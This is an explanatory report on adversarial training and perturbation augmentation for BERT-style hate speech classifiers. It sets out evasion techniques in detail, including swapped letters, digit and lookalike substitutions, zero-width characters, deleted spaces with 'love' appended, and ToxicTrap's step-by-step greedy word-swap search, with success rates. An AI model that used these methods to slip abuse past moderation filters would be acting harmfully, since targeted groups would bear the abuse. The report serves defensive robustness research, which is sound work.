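# Adversarial training and perturbation augmentation for hate speech classifiers

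## What does it mean to train a hate speech classifier against attacks?

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a post is hateful. Social media platforms and news sites use such programs because they receive far more posts than human moderators could read. Hate speech is abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Many hate speech tools and datasets also cover toxicity, a wider class of rude, abusive or threatening text that includes plain insults between two people.

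People who want to post abuse have a reason to evade a hate speech classifier, and a misspelling or an odd phrase is sometimes enough to fool it. One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers collect texts that fool the classifier, label them correctly and train the classifier on them. Perturbation augmentation is a simpler, related method that adds altered copies of training posts to the training data, whether or not those copies fool the classifier.

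### How the classifier reaches a decision

Most of these classifiers start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a neural network trained to predict missing words in a very large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by adding a small output layer, called the classification head, and adjusting the network's parameters so that its outputs match the labels people have given to posts, hateful or not. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa this way to make its first classifier, using 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets, 22% of them hateful or toxic.

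The classifier outputs a score *p* between 0 and 1, loosely the probability that the post is hateful. A loss function measures how far the score is from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which gives a loss of −ln *p* for a hateful post and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. A hateful post with a score of 0.91 has a loss of 0.09, and the same post with a score of 0.38 has a loss of 0.97. Training lowers the average loss over all the labelled posts.

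Somebody still has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as "hateful". *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) used 0.5 for Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.) A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more hateful ones. Talk, a commenting system for websites, had a default of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A commenter whose text scored above that got a warning and a chance to rewrite it, which also let anyone trying to evade the classifier test their wording. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a moderator.

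Misspellings work because they change the pieces of text these models receive. A tokeniser first cuts the post into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, keeps a word whole if the vocabulary contains it; otherwise it takes the longest fragment that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a typo for "nature", which is split into *nat*, *ue* and *e*. Each piece has its own vector of numbers, and none of these three pieces has much to do with nature.

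A classifier might score the invented post "Immigrants are useless" at 0.91 for hate speech. If the writer types "usleess" instead, a human reader still easily understands the word, but the tokeniser might split it into *us*, *lee* and *ss*. In the training data, those fragments mostly belonged to different words, so the score might drop to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the post would then go through.

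Attacks do considerable damage in real tests. When *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) deleted characters at a rate of 15% in a sample of 3,000 tweets, the F1 score of a RoBERTa classifier (a measure defined below) fell by 21 points to 76%. Targeted changes do more harm. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) lists an attack by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma that used lookalike letters and invisible zero-width characters to reduce the accuracy of a hate speech classifier built on ALBERT, a relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%.

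A different tokeniser helps only if the model was pretrained with it. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenisers with smaller pieces split misspelled text more consistently than those that keep whole words. But *Noisy Text Data* found that replacing WordPiece with character sequences in an already pretrained BERT made performance worse.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of adversarial training as a single formula. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) small over inputs *x* and their labels *y*. Adversarial training lets an opponent alter each input first. Written for text, the objective is

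$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

where *D* is the distribution of labelled posts and *S*(*x*) is the set of texts into which the opponent may turn *x*. The maximum is the attack: among all allowed versions of a post, find the one with the highest loss. The minimum is the training: choose parameters so that even these worst versions have a low loss on average. In the invented example, *S*(*x*) might contain every version of "Immigrants are useless" with two neighbouring letters swapped. The original has a loss of 0.09 and "usleess" has 0.97. If no other swap does worse, 0.97 is the number that training has to bring down.

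The formula is appealing because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for every allowed change to a post, none of those changes can make the model misclassify it.

Perturbation augmentation in effect replaces the maximum with a random draw from *S*(*x*). This takes much less computation, but a random change can be far milder than the worst one. *Adv-BERT* (2020) inserted typing errors into sentences that BERT classified by sentiment. One typo in a random word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%, while one in the most informative word, identified using the model's gradients, lowered it to 69.0%.

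Nobody can compute the true maximum for any but very short texts. If an attacker may replace up to two words in a twenty-word post and has twenty candidates for each, there are 76,400 altered versions. The total grows exponentially with the number of words open to replacement, as Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. Attack programs therefore search by rules of thumb, and training covers only the few bad cases they find, so the guarantee no longer holds.

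### Which changes should count as allowed?

A more fundamental problem is how to define *S*(*x*) for text. Mądry and colleagues worked on images, where one can change each pixel value by a tiny fixed amount and be fairly sure that the picture still shows the same thing. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no such margin, because a reader can always see that two different sentences differ. In their example, changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" replaces only one word but loses the original meaning.

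The choice of *S*(*x*), the set of allowed perturbations, matters because the label *y* stays fixed inside the maximum. If *S*(*x*) for the hateful sentence "Immigrants are useless" includes replacing "immigrants" with "umbrellas", the objective trains the classifier to label "Umbrellas are useless" as hateful.

Attack programs can change a text's meaning so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) limited their word swaps with three rules: change at most 10% of the words, keep the part of speech, and keep the sentence's similarity to the original, as measured by a separate language model, above 0.84. Yet one of their examples of a successful attack changed a tweet's description of a band's arena tour from "shitty" to "wild". The classifier then labelled the tweet benign, which was arguably correct.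 Rusert and colleagues see this as a general problem, since ordinary synonyms for an offensive word tend to be less offensive, and substituting them changes the meaning. They asked human reviewers whether each altered text still meant the same as the original.

Studies of other text classifiers suggest that many synonym attacks change a text's meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an altered text kept its meaning, and set 4 as the pass mark. Two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's rules to match human judgement, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve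 meaning. Morris and colleagues also found that training on the original TextFooler examples lowered the model's accuracy, while training on examples made under the stricter rules did not.

A high success rate for synonym swaps is weak evidence about a hate speech classifier unless people have checked that the swaps preserve the meaning. Misspellings and lookalike letters provide stronger evidence because readers can work out the original words. The text looks tampered with, but someone posting abuse may not mind as long as the intended readers understand it.

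### Where the attacks come from

Developers can get attacks to train on from programs that alter text, from small changes to the model's word vectors, or from human writers.

An attack program changes characters, words or whole sentences in a text and keeps the changes that push the classifier's score in the wrong direction. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) sort these programs by whether they change characters, words or sentences, and by their access to the model they attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attack also uses its parameters and gradients.

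Word-vector perturbation changes the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, instead of changing the text. Training can shift these numbers slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. *S* is then easy to define again as a maximum distance, much as with images. However, a shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word that someone could type.

People can write adversarial posts from scratch, without a list of permitted swaps or an existing post to alter. Vidgen and colleagues asked trained annotators to write posts that would trick a classifier, showed them its predictions as they worked, and retrained it on those posts over several rounds.

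Edits also differ in whether they change the correct label. "Immigrants are usleess" keeps the original's label and belongs in *S*(*x*), while "Umbrellas are useless" reverses it. An edit that reverses the label, called a contrast edit, is useful for training only with its new label, as an example of where hatefulness stops. Vidgen and colleagues call such edits perturbations, but the literature on attack programs normally uses that word only for changes that keep the label.

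### Three datasets that recur

Jigsaw's comment data consists of two collections, both released for contests on the website Kaggle. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) describes one as about 230,000 Wikipedia comments with six labels, such as "threat" and "insult", and the other as about two million comments, each scored by the share of raters who found it toxic and counted as toxic at 0.5 or more. The larger set comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017, and *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 7.99% of the set is toxic. Papers sometimes confuse the two collections. Bespalov and colleagues, for example, describe their Jigsaw data as Wikipedia talk pages but list a label, for sexually explicit text, that belongs to the Civil Comments set.

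In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from a lexicon of hate speech and had at least three crowd workers sort each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. By majority vote, only 5% of the resulting 24,802 tweets were hate speech and 76% were offensive language.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test suite, not a training set. It has 3,728 short entries, 68.8% of them hateful, for 29 functional tests. Eighteen tests cover different ways of expressing hate, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Five of the tests use altered spellings. Perspective's accuracy was 98.6% on plainly worded hatred but 68.2% on hatred spelled with digits in place of letters.

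### How researchers measure success

Suppose that a classifier sorts 1,000 unaltered posts, of which 80 are hateful, roughly the toxic share in Civil Comments. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not hateful | 40 | 880 | 920 |

The usual measures follow from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
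|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all posts with the right answer | 940 / 1,000 = 94% |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are hateful | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Recall | share of hateful posts that the classifier flags | 60 / 80 = 75% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless posts that it flags | 40 / 920 = 4.3% |
| F1 for the hateful class | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
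| Macro F1 | plain average of the F1 scores of both classes (0.67 and 0.97) | 0.82 |

Accuracy is a poor measure when hateful posts are rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 92% accuracy on these posts, though its macro F1 would be only 0.48. Averages that weight each class by its size have the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate speech class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61.

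All of these values depend on the threshold, except the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect ranking. A good AUC doesn't show that the threshold in use is sensible.

Suppose a program now attacks the 60 hateful posts that the classifier caught and gets 45 of them past it. The attack success rate is 45/60, or 75%, and the adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked posts that the classifier still labels correctly, is 25%. Recall over all 80 hateful posts falls from 75% to 19%. Accuracy over the full 1,000 posts falls only from 94% to 89.5%, because an attacker has no reason to alter the 920 harmless ones.

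Results therefore depend on which texts a study attacks. Bespalov and colleagues attack only toxic texts that the model first classified correctly. Other studies attack every class and report accuracy over the whole test set, in which case accuracy after the attack equals clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered text) times one minus the success rate. For example, *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a BERT result with a clean accuracy of 0.832 and a success rate of 0.383, which gives an accuracy of 0.513 after the attack. For human attackers, the corresponding figure is the model error rate, the share of annotators' entries in a round that the target model mislabels.

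### Old attacks and fresh ones

After retraining, a developer can test the new classifier on the texts that fooled the old one, or run the attack again against the new one. The first test takes less computation and nearly always makes the classifier look more robust than the second does.

Si and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to test a model on attack texts written against an earlier copy. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 5.66%. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same data without any defence, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The new copies scored 45.36% and 45.80% on the old attack texts, so changing the seed appeared to have raised accuracy by about 40 points. When TextFooler attacked the new copies directly, their accuracy fell to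 3.46% and 2.97%. The first attack had exploited weaknesses specific to the original copy, and the new copies had different ones.

An attack run again from scratch against the retrained model is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a stricter standard, in which the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. Replay is still useful for the narrow purpose of checking whether a known trick that posters copy from one another gets through. For robustness in general, the minimum test is to rerun the same attack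 program against the retrained classifier, as Bespalov and colleagues did, and a determined attacker may well do better than the rerun.

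## How does training on machine-altered posts work, and how much does it help?

The simplest programs for altering posts apply one fixed rule, such as swapping two letters, without using a classifier. More elaborate programs search for changes that fool a particular classifier. Retraining on the altered posts usually makes a classifier more robust to further changes of the same kind, but the gain varies a great deal between datasets. Programs that swap words also sometimes remove the abuse from a post that is still labeled abusive.

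### Changes made by fixed rules

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested six fixed rules for altering text on seven pairings of a hate speech classifier with a dataset. Two of the classifiers took short character sequences as input and were trained on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or ordinary comments. The other five took whole words as input and were trained on tweets. Of these five, two used the Davidson tweets, one with the original three classes and one with "offensive" merged into "not hateful". Two used about 16,000 tweets labeled racist, sexist or neither, and the last used 2,435 tweets from a collection on hatred of refugees and Muslims.

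All seven classifiers use architectures that predate BERT. The word models don't split words into fragments, so they replace every word outside their vocabulary, whether a misspelt slur or a misspelt compliment, with the same "unknown" token.

The rules are easy to automate. One swaps two letters inside each word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last in place because readers rely on those most. Another replaces letters with similar-looking digits (leetspeak). A third splits each word at a random point, and a fourth deletes every space in the post. The last two add 10 to 50 random words to the end of the post, one drawing them from a list of common English words and the other from the non-hateful posts in the training data.

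For each rule, the researchers made one altered copy of every training post, hateful or not, with the same label, which doubled the training set. They called this adversarial training, but this report calls it perturbation augmentation because they didn't check whether the copies fooled a classifier. They then applied the same rule to the hateful posts in the test set. The table shows the F1 score for the hateful class under attack, before and after retraining, for three of the seven pairings.

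| Change to the hateful test posts | Character model, Wikipedia comments | Neural word model, racist and sexist tweets | Word-based logistic regression, Davidson tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Inner letters swapped | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.30 → 0.42 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Words split by a space | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
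| All spaces deleted | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| Words from non-hateful posts added | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.30 |

Retraining raised the score under attack by at least 0.04 in 33 of the 42 combinations of a pairing and a rule, lowered it in four and made practically no difference in five.

The number of spellings a rule can produce explains much of this pattern. The digit rule turns "immigrants" into exactly one new word, and after retraining a word model has that word in its vocabulary. The splitting rule can break "immigrants" in nine places, and the swapping rule can produce 27 different misspellings, so one altered copy of each training post covers only some of them. When the program deletes all the spaces, the whole post becomes a single unknown word, and adding it to the vocabulary through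 retraining helps only if somebody posts exactly the same comment again.

Adding friendly words to the end of a hateful post exploits a different weakness. The post is still hateful, but a classifier weighs all the words together, so enough harmless ones can outweigh the abuse. Retraining on altered copies of both classes should make the added words uninformative, because they now appear in hateful and harmless posts alike. This worked on most of the datasets but failed on the three-class Davidson tweets, where hate speech is rare. Gröndahl and colleagues suspect the imbalance caused the failure. Nearly all the altered copies in that set come from posts that are not hate speech, so the added words probably became evidence against the hate label.

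The researchers also combined two of the changes by deleting every space and adding the single word "love". F1 dropped to 0.01 or less for all five word models and to 0.52–0.55 for the character models. Google's Perspective gave "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" a toxicity score of 0.97, which fell to 0.37 after the change. The researchers do not report retraining any models against this combination.

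These gains are close to a best case, since the test used the same rule that produced the training copies. The paper also doesn't show how retraining affected performance on unaltered posts. The only hints come from the researchers' poster on a smaller version of the experiment, *Evading hate-speech detection*, which covers five classifiers, letter swaps and the two word-adding rules. It reports that training on letter swaps improved the character models on the original test data. It mentions no marked harm except to word-based logistic regression, but gives no figures for either result.

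In the poster version, retraining reduced the damage from attacks in 12 of 15 tests. In one of the three failures, retraining lowered a neural word model's F1 on the Davidson tweets under letter swaps by 0.13. In the full paper, the same kind of model gained 0.04. Because the model had so few hateful tweets to learn from, differences of this size may be mostly due to chance.

### Undoing the changes before classification

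A developer can often undo changes made by a fixed rule without retraining the classifier. Gröndahl and colleagues ran the letter-swapped posts through an off-the-shelf spell checker before classifying them. In six of the seven pairings, the resulting F1 was within 0.05 of the F1 after retraining, and in three it was slightly better. The exception was the small refugee dataset, where F1 was 0.43 with the spell checker and 0.61 with retraining. For the character models, deleting all spaces from the training and test posts lowered F1 by at most 0.03 and meant that changes in spacing had no effect.

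Rusert and colleagues found the same for lookalike characters. When an attack replaced letters with visually similar symbols, the share of offensive tweets that five classifiers caught fell an average of 37 percentage points. When the researchers first changed the symbols back to plain letters, it fell only 7 points. Splitting run-together text back into words helped less. One classifier lost 64 points when an attack deleted spaces and added the word "love", and it still lost 33 when the researchers split the text first.

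Word substitutions are harder to reverse because the altered post may consist entirely of real words. Rusert and colleagues built such an attack for someone who cannot query the platform's classifier and uses a different one as a stand-in. Their program finds the words that most influence the stand-in's score, then tries the 20 nearest words in a set of word vectors as substitutes. To get good replacements, the researchers adjusted the vectors on 8.5 million deleted tweets that offensive language classifiers had not flagged. With the adjusted vectors, the program changed "shit" to "shxt", a spelling that real users had invented.

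Before the attack, the classifiers caught 54% to 69% of offensive tweets. The attack lowered that share by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the classifier and the stand-in. In a sample of 50 altered tweets, crowd workers judged that 62% kept their full meaning and 34% kept part of it. Rusert and colleagues recommend periodically retraining classifiers on new collections of deleted tweets, but did not retrain any themselves.

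### Word swaps chosen without the target model

*Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) tests retraining on word swaps. The researchers merged posts from Ask.fm, MySpace, Twitter and YouTube into a training set with 4,789 examples of bullying and 72,243 other posts. A simple stand-in classifier, trained on posts from a separate website, picked out the words that contributed most to a bullying label. BERT or a similar language model then proposed replacements that would fit the sentence. The program produced up to five altered copies of each bullying post and kept them whether or not they fooled a classifier.

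The order of training mattered. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the original posts for ten passes through the data, then on the enlarged set for two more. When they used the enlarged set from the start, the extra copies did not help.

Before retraining, the classifier caught 53.7% of the unaltered bullying posts in the test set and 39.0% of those with BERT's substitutions. Retraining on BERT's substitutions raised the share it caught of the BERT-altered posts to 58.5%. Some of the gain carried over to substitutions from other programs. For example, the share of bullying posts it caught after alteration by BART, another language model, rose from 37.8% to 57.8%.

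Training on altered copies made with plain BERT slightly lowered F1 on ordinary text, from 0.563 to 0.538. Another program used a version of BERT trained on abusive language and allowed only replacements close to the original word. Training on its copies left F1 at 0.562 but gave less protection, raising recall on posts altered by other programs by an average of 0.111, compared with 0.158 for the plain BERT copies.

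Some of the gain in recall may have come from the classifier flagging more posts of every kind. The researchers copied only bullying posts, which raised their share of the training data from 6% to 28%, and recall doesn't count harmless posts flagged by mistake. But the kind of alteration seems to have mattered as well as the number of copies. In the same experiment, an older method called Easy Data Augmentation, which uses a thesaurus and random edits, produced a similar number of extra bullying posts. Training on them raised recall by 27 percentage points on posts altered by that method but lowered it by 3 points on posts with BERT's substitutions. Even so, a fall in F1 together with a rise in recall would fit an increase in false alarms, which the study doesn't report separately.

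Some of the altered copies were no longer bullying. For "I don't get why people like u", BERT's fifth suggestion was "I don't get why boys hate u", which is closer to sympathy. An automatic similarity measure gave this suggestion 0.807 and BERT's first suggestion 0.809, so it would not have helped filter out the reversal.

### ToxicTrap, an attack that searches for weak points

Bespalov and colleagues went further and searched for changes that fool one particular classifier. Their program, ToxicTrap, looks only for changes that make the classifier label toxic text as benign.

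1. Take a toxic post that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Replace each word in turn with an "unknown" token and record how much the classifier's benign score changes. Rank the words by the size of the change.
3. For the top word, generate alternatives by inserting or deleting a character, swapping two neighbouring characters or substituting a lookalike. Add the 20 nearest words in a set of word vectors designed to put synonyms close together.
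4. Discard any alternative that breaks the limits on part of speech, sentence similarity and the share of changed words.
5. Keep the alternative that raises the benign score most. If the classifier now labels the post benign, stop. Otherwise, move on to the next word until the limit on changed words is reached.

For example, the invented post "Immigrants are useless" might have a hate score of 0.91. If masking "useless" lowers the score to 0.30, masking "immigrants" lowers it to 0.52 and masking "are" barely changes it, the program starts with "useless", so it tries replacements for that word first. Replacing it with "worthless" might give a score of 0.89, "futile" 0.57 and "usleess" 0.38. The last score is below the threshold of 0.5, so the search ends. Changing one word in three is well over the 10% limit, but the program seems to allow at least one change in a short post. On tweets, it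 altered 19% of the words on average.

Some classifiers can give a post several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". A ToxicTrap attack on these classifiers succeeds only if the benign label scores above 0.5 and every toxic label scores below 0.5.

Bespalov and colleagues attacked three classifiers. One sorts the Davidson tweets into three classes, one labels the Jigsaw comments as toxic or not, and one gives those comments several labels. The attack succeeded on 72.23% of the tweets, 99.27% of the comments with the yes-or-no classifier, and 98.75% with the multi-label one, using just under 50 queries per post. Synonyms alone succeeded on 66.70% of the tweets, so most of the attack's success doesn't depend on misspellings.

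This search is greedy, meaning it makes one change at a time and never goes back. A beam search, which tracks several partly altered versions at once, succeeded on 90.07% of the tweets but needed 442 queries for each. An attacker willing to make more queries could therefore do considerably better than the headline figure for tweets.

### Retraining against ToxicTrap

The researchers first trained each classifier on ordinary posts. They then ran an attack against it on the training data, added the altered posts to that data with their original labels, and trained the classifier further on the mixture. They generated the altered posts only once, against the first version of the model, whereas the objective of Mądry and colleagues requires new worst cases as the model changes. The test was stricter in this respect, because they used ToxicTrap to generate new attacks against the retrained classifier.

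The altered posts came from either ToxicTrap itself or five attack programs adapted from earlier work. Results with the five programs are for tweets only. F1 and recall in the table are for unaltered text, averaged over the classes.

| Classifier | Altered posts in training | Attack success rate | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, three classes | none | 72.23% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| | from ToxicTrap | 11.17% | 0.738 | 0.723 |
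| | from five other programs | 6.08% | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| Jigsaw, yes or no | none | 99.27% | 0.823 | 0.794 |
| | from ToxicTrap | 60.28% | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | none | 98.75% | 0.587 | 0.515 |
| | from ToxicTrap | 71.70% | 0.594 | 0.535 |

Training on posts altered by ToxicTrap did not measurably reduce performance on unaltered text in any of the three cases. Training on posts altered by all five other programs gave the lowest attack success rate, but recall fell by 0.069. Bespalov and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger number of altered posts in the training mixture.

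The protection was much weaker on the Jigsaw comments, where the attack still succeeded 60% to 72% of the time. Class balance may be part of the reason. About 83% of the training tweets are offensive or hateful, compared with 5% of the Jigsaw comments, so a classifier trained on the tweets would tend to label uncertain cases as toxic. Comments also tend to be longer, and a 10% limit allows more changes in a long text. Ordinary traffic on a platform looks more like the Jigsaw data, so the Jigsaw results are a better guide to practice than the 11% success rate on tweets.

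The attack success rate also excludes toxic posts that the classifier missed before any attack. The binary Jigsaw classifier initially caught 59.76% of the toxic test comments. If retraining left that share roughly the same, the classifier would catch about 24% of all toxic comments under attack, up from 0.4% without retraining. For tweets, 96.62% of which were caught before the attack, the same calculation gives 86%, up from 27%.

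Two features of the experiment probably make the results look better than they should. First, the published tests of the retrained classifiers use only greedy searches, although beam search had done far better against the original tweet classifier. Second, ToxicTrap alters only toxic posts, so every altered post in the training data has a toxic label. A classifier could lower the attack success rate by treating odd spellings and unusual synonyms as signs of toxicity, and it would then flag harmless posts by people who type badly. Gröndahl and colleagues avoided this problem in their fixed-rule experiment by altering posts of every class. Bespalov and colleagues could rule it out by altering harmless posts in the same way and counting the false alarms, but they report no such test.

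### Was ToxicTrap really an unseen attack?

Bespalov and colleagues describe the 6.08% result as robustness to an "unseen" attack because ToxicTrap was not one of the five programs that produced the training posts. But those programs make almost all the same changes to posts as ToxicTrap does.

| Change that ToxicTrap makes | Training programs that make it too |
|---|---|
| Inserts a random character | DeepWordBug, TextBugger |
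| Deletes a random character | DeepWordBug, TextBugger |
| Swaps neighbouring characters | TextBugger; DeepWordBug also swaps characters |
| Substitutes a lookalike character | TextBugger |
| Picks one of the 20 nearest words | A2T; TextFooler picks from 50 and TextBugger from 5 |

The fifth program, PWWS, takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Like ToxicTrap, all five rank words by importance and search greedily, and the researchers gave them the same goal of reaching a benign label. The main differences between TextBugger and ToxicTrap are that TextBugger offers five neighbouring words instead of 20 and has looser limits.

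The classifier had therefore trained on every type of change in the test, and only the exact combination was new. That overlap would also explain why training on the five programs worked better than training on ToxicTrap itself. The researchers suggest that an unseen attack may share patterns with the ones used in training.

A harder test would leave a whole type of change out of training, for instance by training on misspellings and testing on synonyms. Of these experiments, the closest is in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, where training on thesaurus synonyms and random edits gave almost no protection against replacements from language models.

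### Altered posts that are no longer abusive

Several of Bespalov and colleagues' example substitutions removed an insult, which can make the original label wrong. In "More queer lady Templars", PWWS replaced "queer" with "curious", so the post was no longer abusive. A version of ToxicTrap with a wider choice of synonyms replaced it with "cheerful". Another version of ToxicTrap changed "white race traitors" to "white race members". In a tweet containing a slur for lesbians that is also a word for a sea wall, A2T replaced the slur with "levee" and TextFooler replaced it with "embankment", but the tweet was still abusive because of its other insults.

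A few of the original labels also look doubtful. In one case, the attack succeeded by changing "weed" to "pot" in a tweet about someone whose neighbours hate them for smoking and playing loud music, but neither version seems toxic.

Character changes are less likely to alter whether a post is hateful. For example, the recommended version of ToxicTrap replaced a single "t" in the "white race traitors" tweet with a lookalike, which left the tweet as hateful as before.

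Wrong labels inflate the attack success rate before retraining. If an altered post is no longer hateful but is still labelled hateful, correctly classifying it as benign counts as a successful attack. Wrong labels may also explain some of the recall lost after training on posts altered by the five programs, three of which use only synonyms. Morris and colleagues saw a similar loss with TextFooler's original examples. But nobody has measured how many of the training tweets were mislabelled.

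More recent evidence on word-level attacks is somewhat reassuring, although the sample is tiny. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reran an earlier study's attacks on three datasets and again found that word changes succeeded most often. The researchers checked ten altered texts by hand and judged that, for every attack except paraphrasing, 70% to 100% were as hateful as the originals. In their tests, a restricted form of TextFooler almost never changed the words that name the targeted group. Such a restriction would have prevented the "lady Templars" substitutions, but it would not stop a program from softening the insult.

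### What happens when the classifier is updated

Platforms keep retraining their classifiers as language changes, mostly on ordinary posts. Omar and Mohaisen (2022) argue in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* that such updates erode the benefit of adversarial training. They attribute this to new data shifting the model's parameters away from the values learned from altered examples. If they are right, developers would have to generate new altered posts for each update, or at least keep the old ones in the training data.

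Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this. They retrained three pretrained hate speech classifiers on a dataset of ironic tweets to make them more robust, then attacked them using datasets of hateful and offensive tweets. Detecting irony is a different task from detecting hate speech, so a poor result could come from the change of task even if the classifier had retained everything it had learned about attacks. A more direct test would retrain a hardened classifier on newer hate speech data and run the same attack before and after the update.

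## What does perturbing the model's internal word vectors achieve?

Programs such as ToxicTrap must try replacement words one by one, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Word vectors can change by any amount, so developers can use calculus to find a damaging shift directly. Training on the shifted vectors needs no list of synonyms or misspellings. It has slightly improved the classification of ordinary posts, but there is little sound evidence that it helps classifiers recognise disguised abuse.

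### One step in the worst direction

The simplest version is the fast gradient method (FGM), which treats each training post as follows.

1. Compute the loss for the post's word vectors *v* and its correct label.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to *v*. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Move the vectors a fixed distance ε in that direction to get *v*′.
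4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss at *v*′ with the same label, usually together with the loss at *v*.

Step 3 in symbols is

$$v' = v + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where dividing *g* by its own length ensures that the step has length ε however steep the loss is.

For example, suppose a toy classifier represents a toxic post by two numbers, (0.4, 0.2), and multiplies them by the weights (3, 4). The sum of the products, called the logit, is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns this into a toxicity score of 0.88. Since the post is toxic, the loss rises as the logit falls, so the gradient of the loss points opposite to the weights, along (−0.6, −0.8). A step of length 0.5 in that direction moves the vector by (−0.3, −0.4) to (0.1, −0.2). This lowers the logit to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the classifier would let the post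 through. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97.

The effect of a step on the logit depends heavily on its direction. A step of the same length along (0.8, −0.6) would leave the logit at 2.0, which is why random noise is a much weaker test than FGM.

In a classifier this simple, no other step of length 0.5 lowers the logit more. The logit falls by ε times the length of the weight vector, here 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Training can reduce this drop by shortening the weight vector, which makes the score less sensitive to small changes of any kind. It can also move the post's vector further from the point where the classifier changes its answer.

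### Several smaller steps

The loss of a real network curves, so the gradient at the starting point can poorly predict how the loss changes even a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. If a step moves the vectors further than ε from where they started, PGD projects them back to the nearest point within that limit.

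PGD usually finds more damaging perturbations than a single step, but every extra step requires another pass through the network. In one set of experiments, described below, ordinary training took 15 minutes, training with a single step took 28 and training with PGD took 158.

Neither method produces text that someone could type, and replacing a real token can move its vector much further than ε. Only an experiment can show whether robustness to small shifts also protects against typed attacks.

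### Learning how much noise to add

In FGM, ε is a single number that developers choose by trial and error. *HABERTOR* (Tran, Hu and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a list of numbers that the model learns, one for each dimension of the word vectors. The researchers pretrained and fine-tuned HABERTOR, a smaller relative of BERT, on comments from Yahoo News and Yahoo Finance. The full dataset has 1.43 million comments, 7% of them hateful.

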